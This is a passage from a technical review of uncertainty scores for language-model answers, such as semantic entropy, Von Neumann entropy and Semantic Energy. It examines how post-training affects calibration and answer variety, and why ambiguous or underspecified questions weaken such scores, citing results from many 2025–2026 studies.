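Here sᵢ is the similarity of alternative i to the answer, taken from DeBERTa's entailment probability, and wᵢ is the alternative's share of the probability. They measured how well each score identifies answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.414, dissimilarity with random samples 0.505 and dissimilarity with beam search 0.543. With random samples, dissimilarity scored higher than semantic entropy on five of six models. The exception was the assistant version of Gemma 3 4B, where semantic entropy scored 0.293 and dissimilarity scored 0.206 with random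 samples and 0.252 with beam search.

Part of this gain may come from scoring each answer separately rather than from using degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy describes the whole answer distribution, so it gives every answer to a question the same score, while dissimilarity depends on the answer. In the Canberra example, with similarities of only 0 or 1, semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever answer the user receives, but dissimilarity is 0.4 for Canberra and 0.9 for Melbourne.

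*Von Neumann entropy* describes the whole distribution of answers. To calculate it, one divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by the number of answers and takes the entropy of the eigenvalues. If all similarities are 0 or 1 and form clean groups, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the groups' shares of the answers, so the result is ordinary semantic entropy. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 0.20 nats. Grouping would give 0 nats if the two answers were placed together and 0.69 if they were separated.

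In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and other models, grouping answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. Depending on the task, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers, which made the standard score zero. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, the standard score had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, while Von Neumann entropy reached 0.774 on the same samples. The answers must therefore have varied in a way that the grouping hid, so a zero score does not always mean that the model repeated one error in every sample.

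The improvement was inconsistent. On the cheques, Von Neumann entropy scored only 0.581 with GPT-4.1-mini, and on two of the seven tasks with GPT-5.4 it scored almost the same as the standard score. No task had more than 200 questions. Semantic entropy or one of its graded variants came first in only one of 26 combinations of task and model. Methods that also used token probabilities came first in the other 25.

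### How semantic entropy ranks in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of wrong answers on 17 datasets, with the same prompts and the same five samples for every method that needs them. Semantic entropy did poorly. The table shows average AUROC on eight sets of questions, for four open models.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
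| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Length-adjusted entropy over wordings | 0.661 | 0.697 | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Perplexity of a single answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier of internal states | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are on average and needs no extra samples. SAPLMA needs examples with known answers and access to the model's internal states. But semantic entropy also performed worse than entropy over wordings, the measure that grouping answers by meaning was supposed to improve.

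These results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Ciosek and colleagues also took five samples from Llama 3.2 3B, and the discrete version scored 0.860 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems. Li and colleagues report an average of 0.516 for the same model across SVAMP and GSM8K. If semantic entropy had scored 0.860 on their SVAMP questions, its score on GSM8K would have been an implausible 0.17. The format of the answers probably explains much of the gap. Li and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning on these problems, while Ciosek and colleagues followed the *Nature* study, which asked for a single brief sentence. Two chains of reasoning can reach the same number without entailing each other, in which case semantic entropy puts them in different groups.

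The eight sets of questions in the table also suit semantic entropy less well than those in the *Nature* study. Two are multiple-choice, so there are few paraphrases to group, and several supply a passage that contains the answer. The low ranking is therefore good evidence against applying semantic entropy to arbitrary tasks without adapting it, but weaker evidence against its original use.

Semantic entropy still does well on short factual questions without a supporting passage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found it the strongest single method on TriviaQA and on BioASQ, a set of life-science questions, by all four of the paper's measures. Every method did much worse on a harder set of medical questions. The methods it was compared with needed only one pass through the model, while semantic entropy also needed extra samples and entailment checks.

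## When agreement among samples means the answer is right

Semantic entropy and self-consistency scores rest on the same inference: if a model keeps giving the same answer, that answer is probably right. For questions with a single right answer, the argument has three premises:

- The answer distribution reflects the evidence in the training text. The model nearly always gives the same answer when that text settles the question, and its answers vary when the text says little or contradicts itself.
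- Later training, which turns the model into an assistant, leaves the distribution intact.
- Errors scatter over many wrong answers, while the truth does not, as self-consistency already assumes.

Agreement among samples is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers tend to vary from sample to sample. This condition can fail when the training text is wrong. A model that accurately reflects a widespread misconception in that text will repeat it in every sample, and the agreement will show only how common the misconception is.

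### How next-token training can calibrate a base model

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this training can calibrate the model's confidence over meanings, even though it doesn't explicitly involve confidence. They draw 50 samples at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence, as in self-consistency but with meanings. A model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence is calibrated.

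Training lowers the model's average loss, where the loss on each answer in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that on all the questions where the model has 70% confidence, its main answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the main answer by 6/7, and that of every other text by 4/3, would reduce its confidence on these questions to 60%. The loss would rise by 0.154 nats when the main answer is right and fall by 0.288 nats when it is wrong, so the average change would be 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would lower the loss.

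The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, so it depends on whether this one is easy. The adjustment is harder because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia opens with "Canberra" half the time and "It's" the other half, and 40% of the "It's" answers go on to name Canberra, so that 70% of all answers name it. To lower that to 60%, the model must cut the opening "Canberra" from 50% to 43%, raise "It's" to 57%, and cut the chance of Canberra after "It's" from 40% to 30%. The network can make the first change only if it can compute, before writing anything, how likely each opening is to lead to Canberra. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if it can compute such probabilities, the adjustment takes only a small extra circuit.

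The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated wherever it can predict its own answer distribution from the question alone, whether or not it predicts the right answer. Trivia questions usually meet this condition, but a mathematics problem that takes ten steps of reasoning usually doesn't, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every case. Models with under a billion parameters were as well calibrated as the largest. They were right less often, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

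Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the samples, as in the example with scattered errors in the section on self-consistency. A low share is therefore a poor reason to reject such a model's answer.

The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to produce the model's answer distribution for GSM8K from the question, without any reasoning. The model was well calibrated when the add-on succeeded but not when it failed, which happened mainly with step-by-step answers. This supports the theory, though only for one family of models and one set of problems.

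The theory covers only questions and answers like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Calibration also describes a model's answers to a whole set of questions. If a calibrated model has 95% confidence on each of 100 questions, about five of its answers are wrong, and the confidence doesn't show which five.

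### What later training does to confidence

Most people use models that have gone through *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. In the same experiments, many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

The training objective gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model's main answer to some type of question is right 70% of the time and its second answer is right the other 30%. The base model's loss is lowest when it gives the two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If training instead rewards right answers, a model that always gives the main answer is rewarded 70% of the time, while one that keeps the 0.7 and 0.3 probabilities is rewarded 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, even though the model has learned nothing new about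 the question.

Not all post-training works this way. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers under the same loss as before. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) instead raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO.

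In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different score, the average probability of the tokens in an answer. On TriviaQA, base models from three families were better calibrated than their post-trained versions. In one family, OLMo 2, they could test the model after each stage of post-training, and they found that every method used had harmed calibration. The theory gives no reason for supervised fine-tuning to harm calibration, but the theory is about the share of samples, not token probabilities.

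They also tried to repair the post-trained model's calibration by using the base model's token probabilities as the confidence in its answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 3. On Natural Questions, the gap fell only from 45 points to 25. Base models are therefore not always a dependable reference, at least when they score another model's answers.

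### How much variety disappears

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often post-training makes all the samples agree. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions at temperature 1 and grouped answers whose spelling overlapped enough. For the post-trained Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1.0% for its base model. This rate changed much less in other models.

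| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral 7B) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Zephyr and Tülu 3 both went through DPO, with different data, and Tülu 3 was then trained further on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu 3 averaged 9.3 groups per question, which was not detectably different from its base model's 9.5, so post-training doesn't necessarily make answers uniform.

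The size of the effect also depends heavily on the method of grouping answers. The Qwen base model's ten answers formed 9.3 groups on average, so the overlap rule must often have separated answers that differed only in wording. When entailment models grouped the post-trained Qwen's answers to the same questions, only 6–9% of the questions had a single group. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, that share was 40% with the overlap rule and 79% with embeddings.

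The gap was widest for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The overlap rule put its answers in a single group on 1% of 200 questions. On 50 of these questions, one embedding model found a single group 78% of the time and another 92%, and their counts of groups per question had a correlation of only 0.03. Two good measures of the same property should pick out the same questions, and these two do not, although Liu treats them as independent confirmation of each other.

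One of Liu's checks is also inconsistent with the method as described. The share of questions with a single group rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for a match rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but a stricter rule can only split groups, so the share should not rise. The share also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, it fell from 32% to 8% when the limit was raised from 40 tokens to 200, partly because longer texts overlap less. The comparison between Qwen3-14B and its base model is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because Liu applied the same rule to both.

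*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) supports the general finding. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, and measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The finished reasoning model had 38% of the base model's variety, and the finished assistant had 34%. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found a substantial drop in the variety of stories, and the larger post-trained models wrote less varied stories in most of its comparisons.

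Liu blamed DPO for most of the loss, but the OLMo 3 results point at least as much to the training data. The reasoning model lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, on reasoning texts written by only two other models, and little after that. The assistant model, which was trained on more varied examples, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 points in DPO. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, kept 93% of the variety. Rewards may therefore push models only weakly towards unanimity in practice, at least with the amount of training these versions received.

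Karouzos and colleagues also made the reasoning model answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but its answers regained almost none of their variety, so the loss of variety comes from the model's weights and not from the reasoning step.

Losing variety doesn't weaken agreement as evidence that an answer is right if the answers that disappear are wrong. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 56% of the time for the base model and 93% of the time for the reasoning model. But every version of the model got at least one of 16 answers right on 94–97% of the problems. On this benchmark, post-training mostly made the model more reliable at giving correct answers it could already reach.

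Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety among correct answers alone to see how much of the loss came from removing errors. On a set of programming problems, 38% of the drop remained, so most of the lost variety had come from errors. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained. Neither figure measures how often post-training settles on a wrong answer, which would mislead an observer.

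Post-training that raises agreement without raising accuracy could make unanimous answers less reliable. Suppose that on the easier half of a set of questions, a base model gives its most common answer 99% of the time, and that answer is right on 99% of those questions. On the harder half, both figures are 70%. Ten samples all agree on 90% of the easier questions and 3% of the harder ones, and about 2% of the unanimous answers across both halves are wrong. If post-training raises the most common answer's share on the harder questions from 70% to 97% without making it right more often, ten samples all agree on 74% of the harder questions, and 14% of the unanimous answers across both halves are wrong.

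### Errors that do not scatter

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted real errors of this kind. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers entailed one another, they classed the error as "self-consistent", which this report calls a unanimous error. Some of these errors would vary in a larger batch or at a higher temperature. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer with 95% probability will give it in all 15 samples 46% of the time.

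Nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of questions on which every sample gave the same wrong answer stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Agreement can be a better sign of a right answer in a larger model even when a larger share of that model's errors are unanimous. Suppose that, going from a smaller model to a larger one, unanimous errors stay at 5% of questions, while varying errors fall from 35% to 10% and unanimous right answers rise from 45% to 75%. A unanimous answer is then wrong about 6% of the time instead of 10%. But the share of errors that are unanimous rises from one in eight to one in three, so a user who checks only the answers that vary would miss more of the larger model's errors as a proportion of the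 total.

Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested how well different scores detect each kind of error. They built one set of answers in which every error was unanimous and another in which every error varied, with equal numbers of errors in each. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | Science: varying errors | Science: unanimous errors | Trivia: varying errors | Trivia: unanimous errors |
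|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's AUROC comes almost entirely from how the researchers chose the errors. A unanimous error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score, so it can tie with a right answer but never score higher. The AUROC can rise slightly above 0.5 only because the ten samples used to compute entropy are not the 15 used to classify the errors. The other rows are more informative because the definition of a unanimous error doesn't force their scores down. Even a classifier that reads the model's internal states, trained on answers marked right or wrong, is worse at telling errors from right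 answers when the errors are unanimous.

Tan, Sun and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. If widespread misconceptions were the main cause, different models should share many of the same errors. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a unanimous one, which is why consulting another model can help. The Llama model is five times larger and probably makes fewer mistakes, which accounts for part of the low overlap.

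Post-training may also cause unanimous errors. A semantically calibrated base model would be right nearly every time its samples all agreed, so it should make few such errors on ordinary trivia. The Qwen models in this study were all post-trained. Counting unanimous errors in base models and their post-trained versions on the same questions would show how many errors post-training creates.

### Using the scores that softmax discards

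Unanimous answers can be wrong quite often. Figures in *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) imply that when all of Qwen3-8B's answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong 25% of the time on TriviaQA and 44% of the time on a Chinese factual test. For Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, the rates were 14% and 23%. The paper proposes a score that can still rank such answers.

The method uses the raw token scores that go into softmax. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so two tokens with raw scores of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with scores of 4 and 2. Earlier research on classifiers found that raw scores tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data. If this is also true of language models, the overall level of the scores may show whether the model has learned much about the subject.

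The procedure samples answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then averages the raw scores of the tokens in each answer and reverses the sign, by analogy with physics, where low energy means stability. A group's energy is the sum over its answers, divided by the total number of samples:

E(C) = −(1/N) Σ z̄ᵢ, over every answer i in group C

Here z̄ᵢ is the average raw score of answer i, and N is the number of samples. If all five answers agree and their average raw score is 20, the energy is −20. If they agree with an average of 12, the energy is −12, which indicates lower reliability, although the semantic entropy is zero in both cases. A group of three answers out of five with an average of 20 also has an energy of −12. The energy therefore depends on both how many answers agree and how high their raw scores are.

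On questions where all the answers agreed, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5, while Semantic Energy scored 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two sets of questions. On all questions together, Semantic Energy's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. These gains are real but far too small to make a unanimous answer safe to trust.

The method also has a weak foundation. Adding the same number to every raw score changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so the loss does not fix the scores' overall level. Ma and colleagues concede that raw scores are not strictly energies, and attribute their usefulness to side effects of how engineers initialise and regularise networks. Much of the gain may be available without extra samples. On the TruthfulQA questions where Liu's samples formed one group, the average entropy of the tokens in a single answer had an AUROC of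 0.603. This is only a rough comparison because the models and questions differ, but Ma and colleagues did not compare their method with token entropy directly, as their only baseline was semantic entropy.

### Whether these methods only cluster outputs

Semantic Energy still begins by grouping a model's own outputs. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, object to this whole approach. Clustering sorts items by similarity, with no labels to show which groups are correct. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly. A related family of methods builds a matrix of similarities between answers and calculates a soft count of the groups from it, which would be 3 for the Canberra example in the previous section. Chen, Da and colleagues argue that a tight group of answers shows only that the model's output is stable, not that the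 answers are correct.

The same criticism, that the score measures only an answer's stability, has been made of methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true. The evidence here is less convincing. It is a plot of the model's internal states in which high-scoring answers lie apart from low-scoring ones. A score that tracked the truth perfectly could produce the same plot, so the separation does not show that the criticism is right.

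Their evidence that the methods disagree is stronger. They scored one set of science questions with three methods, using Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the questions each method ranked as most uncertain. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on either, and the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.40. The table converts these figures into the share of one method's list that also appears on the other's.

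| Methods compared | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and the count of groups | 24% | 28% | 42% |
| Semantic entropy and the model's judgement of its answer | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| The count of groups and the model's judgement of its answer | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| Two random lists | 10% | 20% | 30% |

A company that sent the most uncertain tenth of its questions to a human reviewer would therefore send mostly different questions depending on which method it used. Some of the overlaps between methods are barely above chance. Some of the methods could still track the truth, because two scores that each detect different errors would also overlap little. Such scores would work better together, as Del and colleagues found with agreement and stated confidence.

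One could reply that an uncertainty score should describe what the model has learned, not what is true. If bad data have led a model firmly to a wrong answer, its confidence score should be high, and the fault lies in the training. Chen, Da and colleagues accept the distinction but consider such a score useless for safety. They also point out that researchers already judge uncertainty scores by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

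A more practical reply is that consistency can be useful without matching truth perfectly. Chen, Da and colleagues answer that high average results come from easy cases, where the model's errors vary, and hide the confident errors that do the most damage. The results on unanimous errors support this, but catching the easy cases still helps. On the questions in the *Nature* study, a reviewer who started with the answers with the highest semantic entropy would have found errors faster than one who picked answers at random.

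Clustering a model's outputs can give a score that tracks the truth for some models but not others. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped outputs and measured the share that fell in the largest group. For base models that answered ordinary questions directly, this share was close to the chance of being right, but for many post-trained models it was misleading. How strongly agreement indicates a right answer therefore depends on how the model came to have its answer distribution, which can't be determined from the samples alone.

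Chen, Da and colleagues recommend testing a score by how many errors it catches while falsely flagging fewer than one in 1,000 right answers. This test is harder than AUROC, and better for anyone who plans to act on unflagged answers without checking them. Semantic entropy would catch none of the errors on which all its samples agreed, because any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag every other answer.

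## Questions with more than one defensible answer

The argument for trusting agreement among samples applies to questions with a single right answer, and many ordinary questions don't have one. The two diabetes questions from Tomov and colleagues include one of each kind. If a model names three different hormones that people with type 1 diabetes lack, some of those answers must be wrong. But if it names three different medications for type 2 diabetes, it may be describing medical practice accurately.

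### Two parts of the loss

For a question like the second, the truth is itself a distribution over answers, written p*. If answers turn up with these frequencies and the model gives them probabilities p, its average loss is called the cross-entropy, which Tomov and colleagues split into two parts:

−Σ p*(a) ln p(a) = −Σ p*(a) ln p*(a) + Σ p*(a) ln [p*(a)/p(a)]

The first part is the entropy of the truth, which no model can reduce, and the second is the model's divergence from the truth. The spread of the model's answers does not appear in the equation.

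The table compares a steadier model with the running example. The right shares for the type 2 question, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, are assumed for illustration. All figures except the probabilities are in nats.

| Model's probabilities | Spread | Divergence if only the first answer is right (type 1) | Divergence if the truth is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (type 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0 |
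| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The model with more spread is further from the truth on the type 1 question, but it matches the truth exactly on the type 2 question, where the steadier model is far off.

### Why spread works when one answer is right

When a question has only one right answer, the divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case that explain why semantic entropy and similar scores do well on trivia.

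High entropy forces the divergence up because the distribution cannot put nearly all its probability on any one answer, including the right one. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.90 nats, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, so the divergence is at least −ln 0.64, or 0.44 nats. The model's most common answer may still be right, so a vote can succeed even when many individual answers are wrong.

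Low spread can't give the same certainty, because a model may assign high probability to a wrong answer. The second result limits how often this happens. If the entropy is below about 0.2 nats, one answer has a probability of at least 0.95, so a confident mistake has a loss of at least −ln 0.05, or 3 nats. A model whose loss averages 0.3 nats can therefore make confident mistakes on at most a tenth of all questions. If it is this confident on 80% of questions, at most one in eight of its confident answers is wrong. With an average loss of 1.2 nats, up to half of them could be wrong. The limit weakens as average loss rises, and post-training may encourage confident errors, which raise that loss quickly.

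### Why no score can tell ignorance from ambiguity

Once the truth may be a distribution, both guarantees disappear, and Tomov and colleagues prove that nothing computed from the model's answer distribution can replace them. For example, suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence is zero if the truth is the same distribution, but −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, if only the third answer is right. Entropy, the share of the most common answer and any other function of the model's distribution have the same value in both cases. With K possible answers, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/K, so the divergences in the two cases differ by at least ln K. More samples can't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the answer distribution exactly.

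Disagreement between models has the same problem. Three models that are each certain of a different answer disagree as much as three models can, but if the three answers are equally good, the average of their distributions is exactly right.

The proof assumes an observer who has only the answer distribution. Someone who also knows that the question has one right answer can still treat high spread as a warning. Someone who knows that many answers are equally good can treat low spread as a warning, because it then guarantees a large divergence. For example, a model that outputs "four" every time it simulates a die roll has no spread and describes the die badly. So ambiguity defeats these scores only because the observer doesn't know how ambiguous the question is and can't learn it from the samples.

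### A truth made from Wikipedia

Testing this on real models requires questions whose true distribution of answers is known. Tomov and colleagues built two such sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, from existing collections of questions with several accepted answers. They used GPT-4.1 mini to rephrase each question so that it asked for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched 65 million English Wikipedia passages for ones containing both a keyword from the question and an accepted answer. A passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded the company, so they used Gemma 3 12B to check whether each passage stated the fact.

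The researchers used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its true probability. The fire triangle question had 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives roughly 35%, 36% and 28%. The question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen* had 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The researchers dropped any question where an accepted answer had no passages, which left 468 questions in MAQA* and 2,553 in AmbigQA*.

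They tested the base and post-trained versions of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They drew 30 samples per question to estimate each answer distribution, and measured how often, given two questions, a score ranked the one with the larger divergence higher. As with AUROC, 0.5 is what guessing would give. The table shows averages over all six versions.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
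|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer text | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Small network trained on internal states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Every kind of score performed close to chance on MAQA* and only somewhat better on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. The theorems don't cover scores computed from a model's internal states, so the evidence for those is purely experimental. A method designed for ambiguous questions, which checks whether a model changes its answer after the prompt suggests another one, averaged 0.56 and 0.61, about the same as semantic entropy. Many scores ranked the most ambiguous questions backwards, as one would expect from the example of the die.

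Semantic entropy did worse with larger models on MAQA*. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 27-billion-parameter one, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA* but rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that the small model has often learned none of the accepted answers, so the variation in its outputs still reflects missing knowledge, while the variation in the large model's outputs increasingly reflects the several answers it has learned. Model size made little difference on AmbigQA*.

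The post-trained versions gave almost the same answer every time to most questions, including ambiguous ones, and their answers were further from the Wikipedia shares than those of their base models. Karouzos and colleagues measured the same loss of variety, but here it counts as an error because the missing answers were right.

### What the Wikipedia counts leave out

It is debatable whether a mismatch with Wikipedia's shares should count as an error. A fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen equally, and the number of passages that mention each one reflects what Wikipedia's writers chose to mention. A model that always answers "fuel" is right every time, but its divergence is about 1.9 nats under the study's rules, which assign a probability of 0.01 to any answer that never appears among the samples. A model that divides its answers evenly between the three components and two wrong ones is wrong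 40% of the time, but its divergence is only 0.5 nats. Anyone who just wants one correct component should prefer the first model. The shares matter more for the diabetes question, but Wikipedia's mentions of a drug still don't show how often doctors should prescribe it.

Tomov and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that language models approach such counts as their training data grow. They did check that the counts were stable, and two other large collections of text gave similar distributions and results. When they also allowed for chance error in small counts, the scores did even worse. This second check offers limited reassurance, because noise in the reference pushes any score towards 0.5 and may also have caused some of the original drop.

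In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) remove this noise by inventing the world the questions are about. They write the rule that decides, for example, whether a journal accepts a paper, and then give the model a memo that reveals only some of the relevant facts. Because they know how often each combination of hidden facts occurs, they can calculate that the paper in one memo has a 0.860 chance of acceptance. They then compare this figure with the probability a model states after seeing other memos and their outcomes.

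Comparing a model's forecasts with the exact probabilities is also a stricter test than checking calibration. A model that gives every paper the overall acceptance rate is perfectly calibrated, but the comparison shows that it can't tell a strong paper from a weak one. However, each paper in this world is either accepted or not, so the benchmark tests forecasts of one unknown outcome rather than choices among several good answers.

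### Too much spread and too little

*Why Don't You Know?* avoids having to find a true distribution by checking only whether each answer is acceptable. It contains 539 questions, each in three versions. The first has one right answer. The second has several, any of which is acceptable, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out a necessary detail, for instance by asking about a language spoken "in that region", so the only acceptable response is to ask what the question means or decline to answer. GPT-5 drafted the versions, and graduate students checked them and rewrote many of the third kind.

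The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. The table gives averages for four of them, on the rejection scale from the section on semantic entropy (0 is random, 1 is perfect).

| Score | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
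| Soft count of the groups | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores performed worse on average when the questions were not limited to those with one right answer. The two kinds of ambiguity hurt performance in opposite ways.

When a question has several valid answers, the measured uncertainty is too high. If a model knows N equally good answers and divides its probability evenly among them, each has probability 1/N and an uncertainty score of −ln(1/N) = ln N. For ten answers this is 2.3 nats, which looks like a serious lack of knowledge. Good answers then get the same scores as mistakes, so a system that rejects uncertain answers will reject many good ones.

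This happens only if the model has learned several of the answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.847 on questions with one right answer to 0.648 on those with several. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it rose slightly, from 0.807 to 0.813. The paper's suggested explanation is that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and keep repeating it. That fits Tomov and colleagues' results on MAQA*, where the scores also performed worst with the largest model.

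When a question is underspecified, the model tends to settle on one reading and answer it consistently. The measured uncertainty is then lower than for ordinary wrong answers, although no answer could be right without more information. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 answered all 539 underspecified questions without asking for clarification, while Llama 3.1 8B asked 19 times.

The prompt probably contributed to these low rates, because it told the models to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how the models behave in open conversation. The prompt is less likely to explain why the answers were consistent, since a model that had to answer could still have picked a different reading each time, and these models mostly kept to the same one.

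Missing details do, however, tend to increase the spread of sampled answers, though less reliably than knowledge gaps do. The results for Llama 3.3 70B imply that an underspecified question had higher semantic entropy than a correctly answered clear one about 73% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary wrong answer.

The problem persists in newer reasoning models. With GPT-5.4, the soft count of groups scored 0.729 on questions with one answer but 0.405 on questions with several, and 0.445 when the study mixed in underspecified ones. With GPT-5.6, counting the distinct meanings scored −0.03 on questions with several valid answers, no better than rejecting answers at random. For GPT-5.4, the score for stated confidence fell least, from 0.625 to 0.542 when all three versions were mixed.

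### Finding out which questions are ambiguous

If the answer distribution can't show how ambiguous a question is, it should be a poor guide to which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* while trying to improve error prediction. Some of their questions have two readings. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite on the continents but mafic rock under the oceans. Other questions are clear but have conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages.

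With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy identified the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the model's internal states. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because the internal states contain information about the question that is not in the answer distribution. On the small set of questions with conflicting evidence, though, the internal states reached an AUROC of at most 0.60.

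Errors became much more common as the uncertainty score rose on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was about the same at low and high scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore trained separate error predictors for the two kinds of question, which improved the results for some uncertainty scores by more than ten points on a 100-point version of the rejection scale. Separate predictors helped even on TriviaQA, the standard example of a dataset with one answer per question. They estimated that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous, so the guarantees for single-answer questions don't strictly apply to the whole dataset.

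### People who read the same text differently

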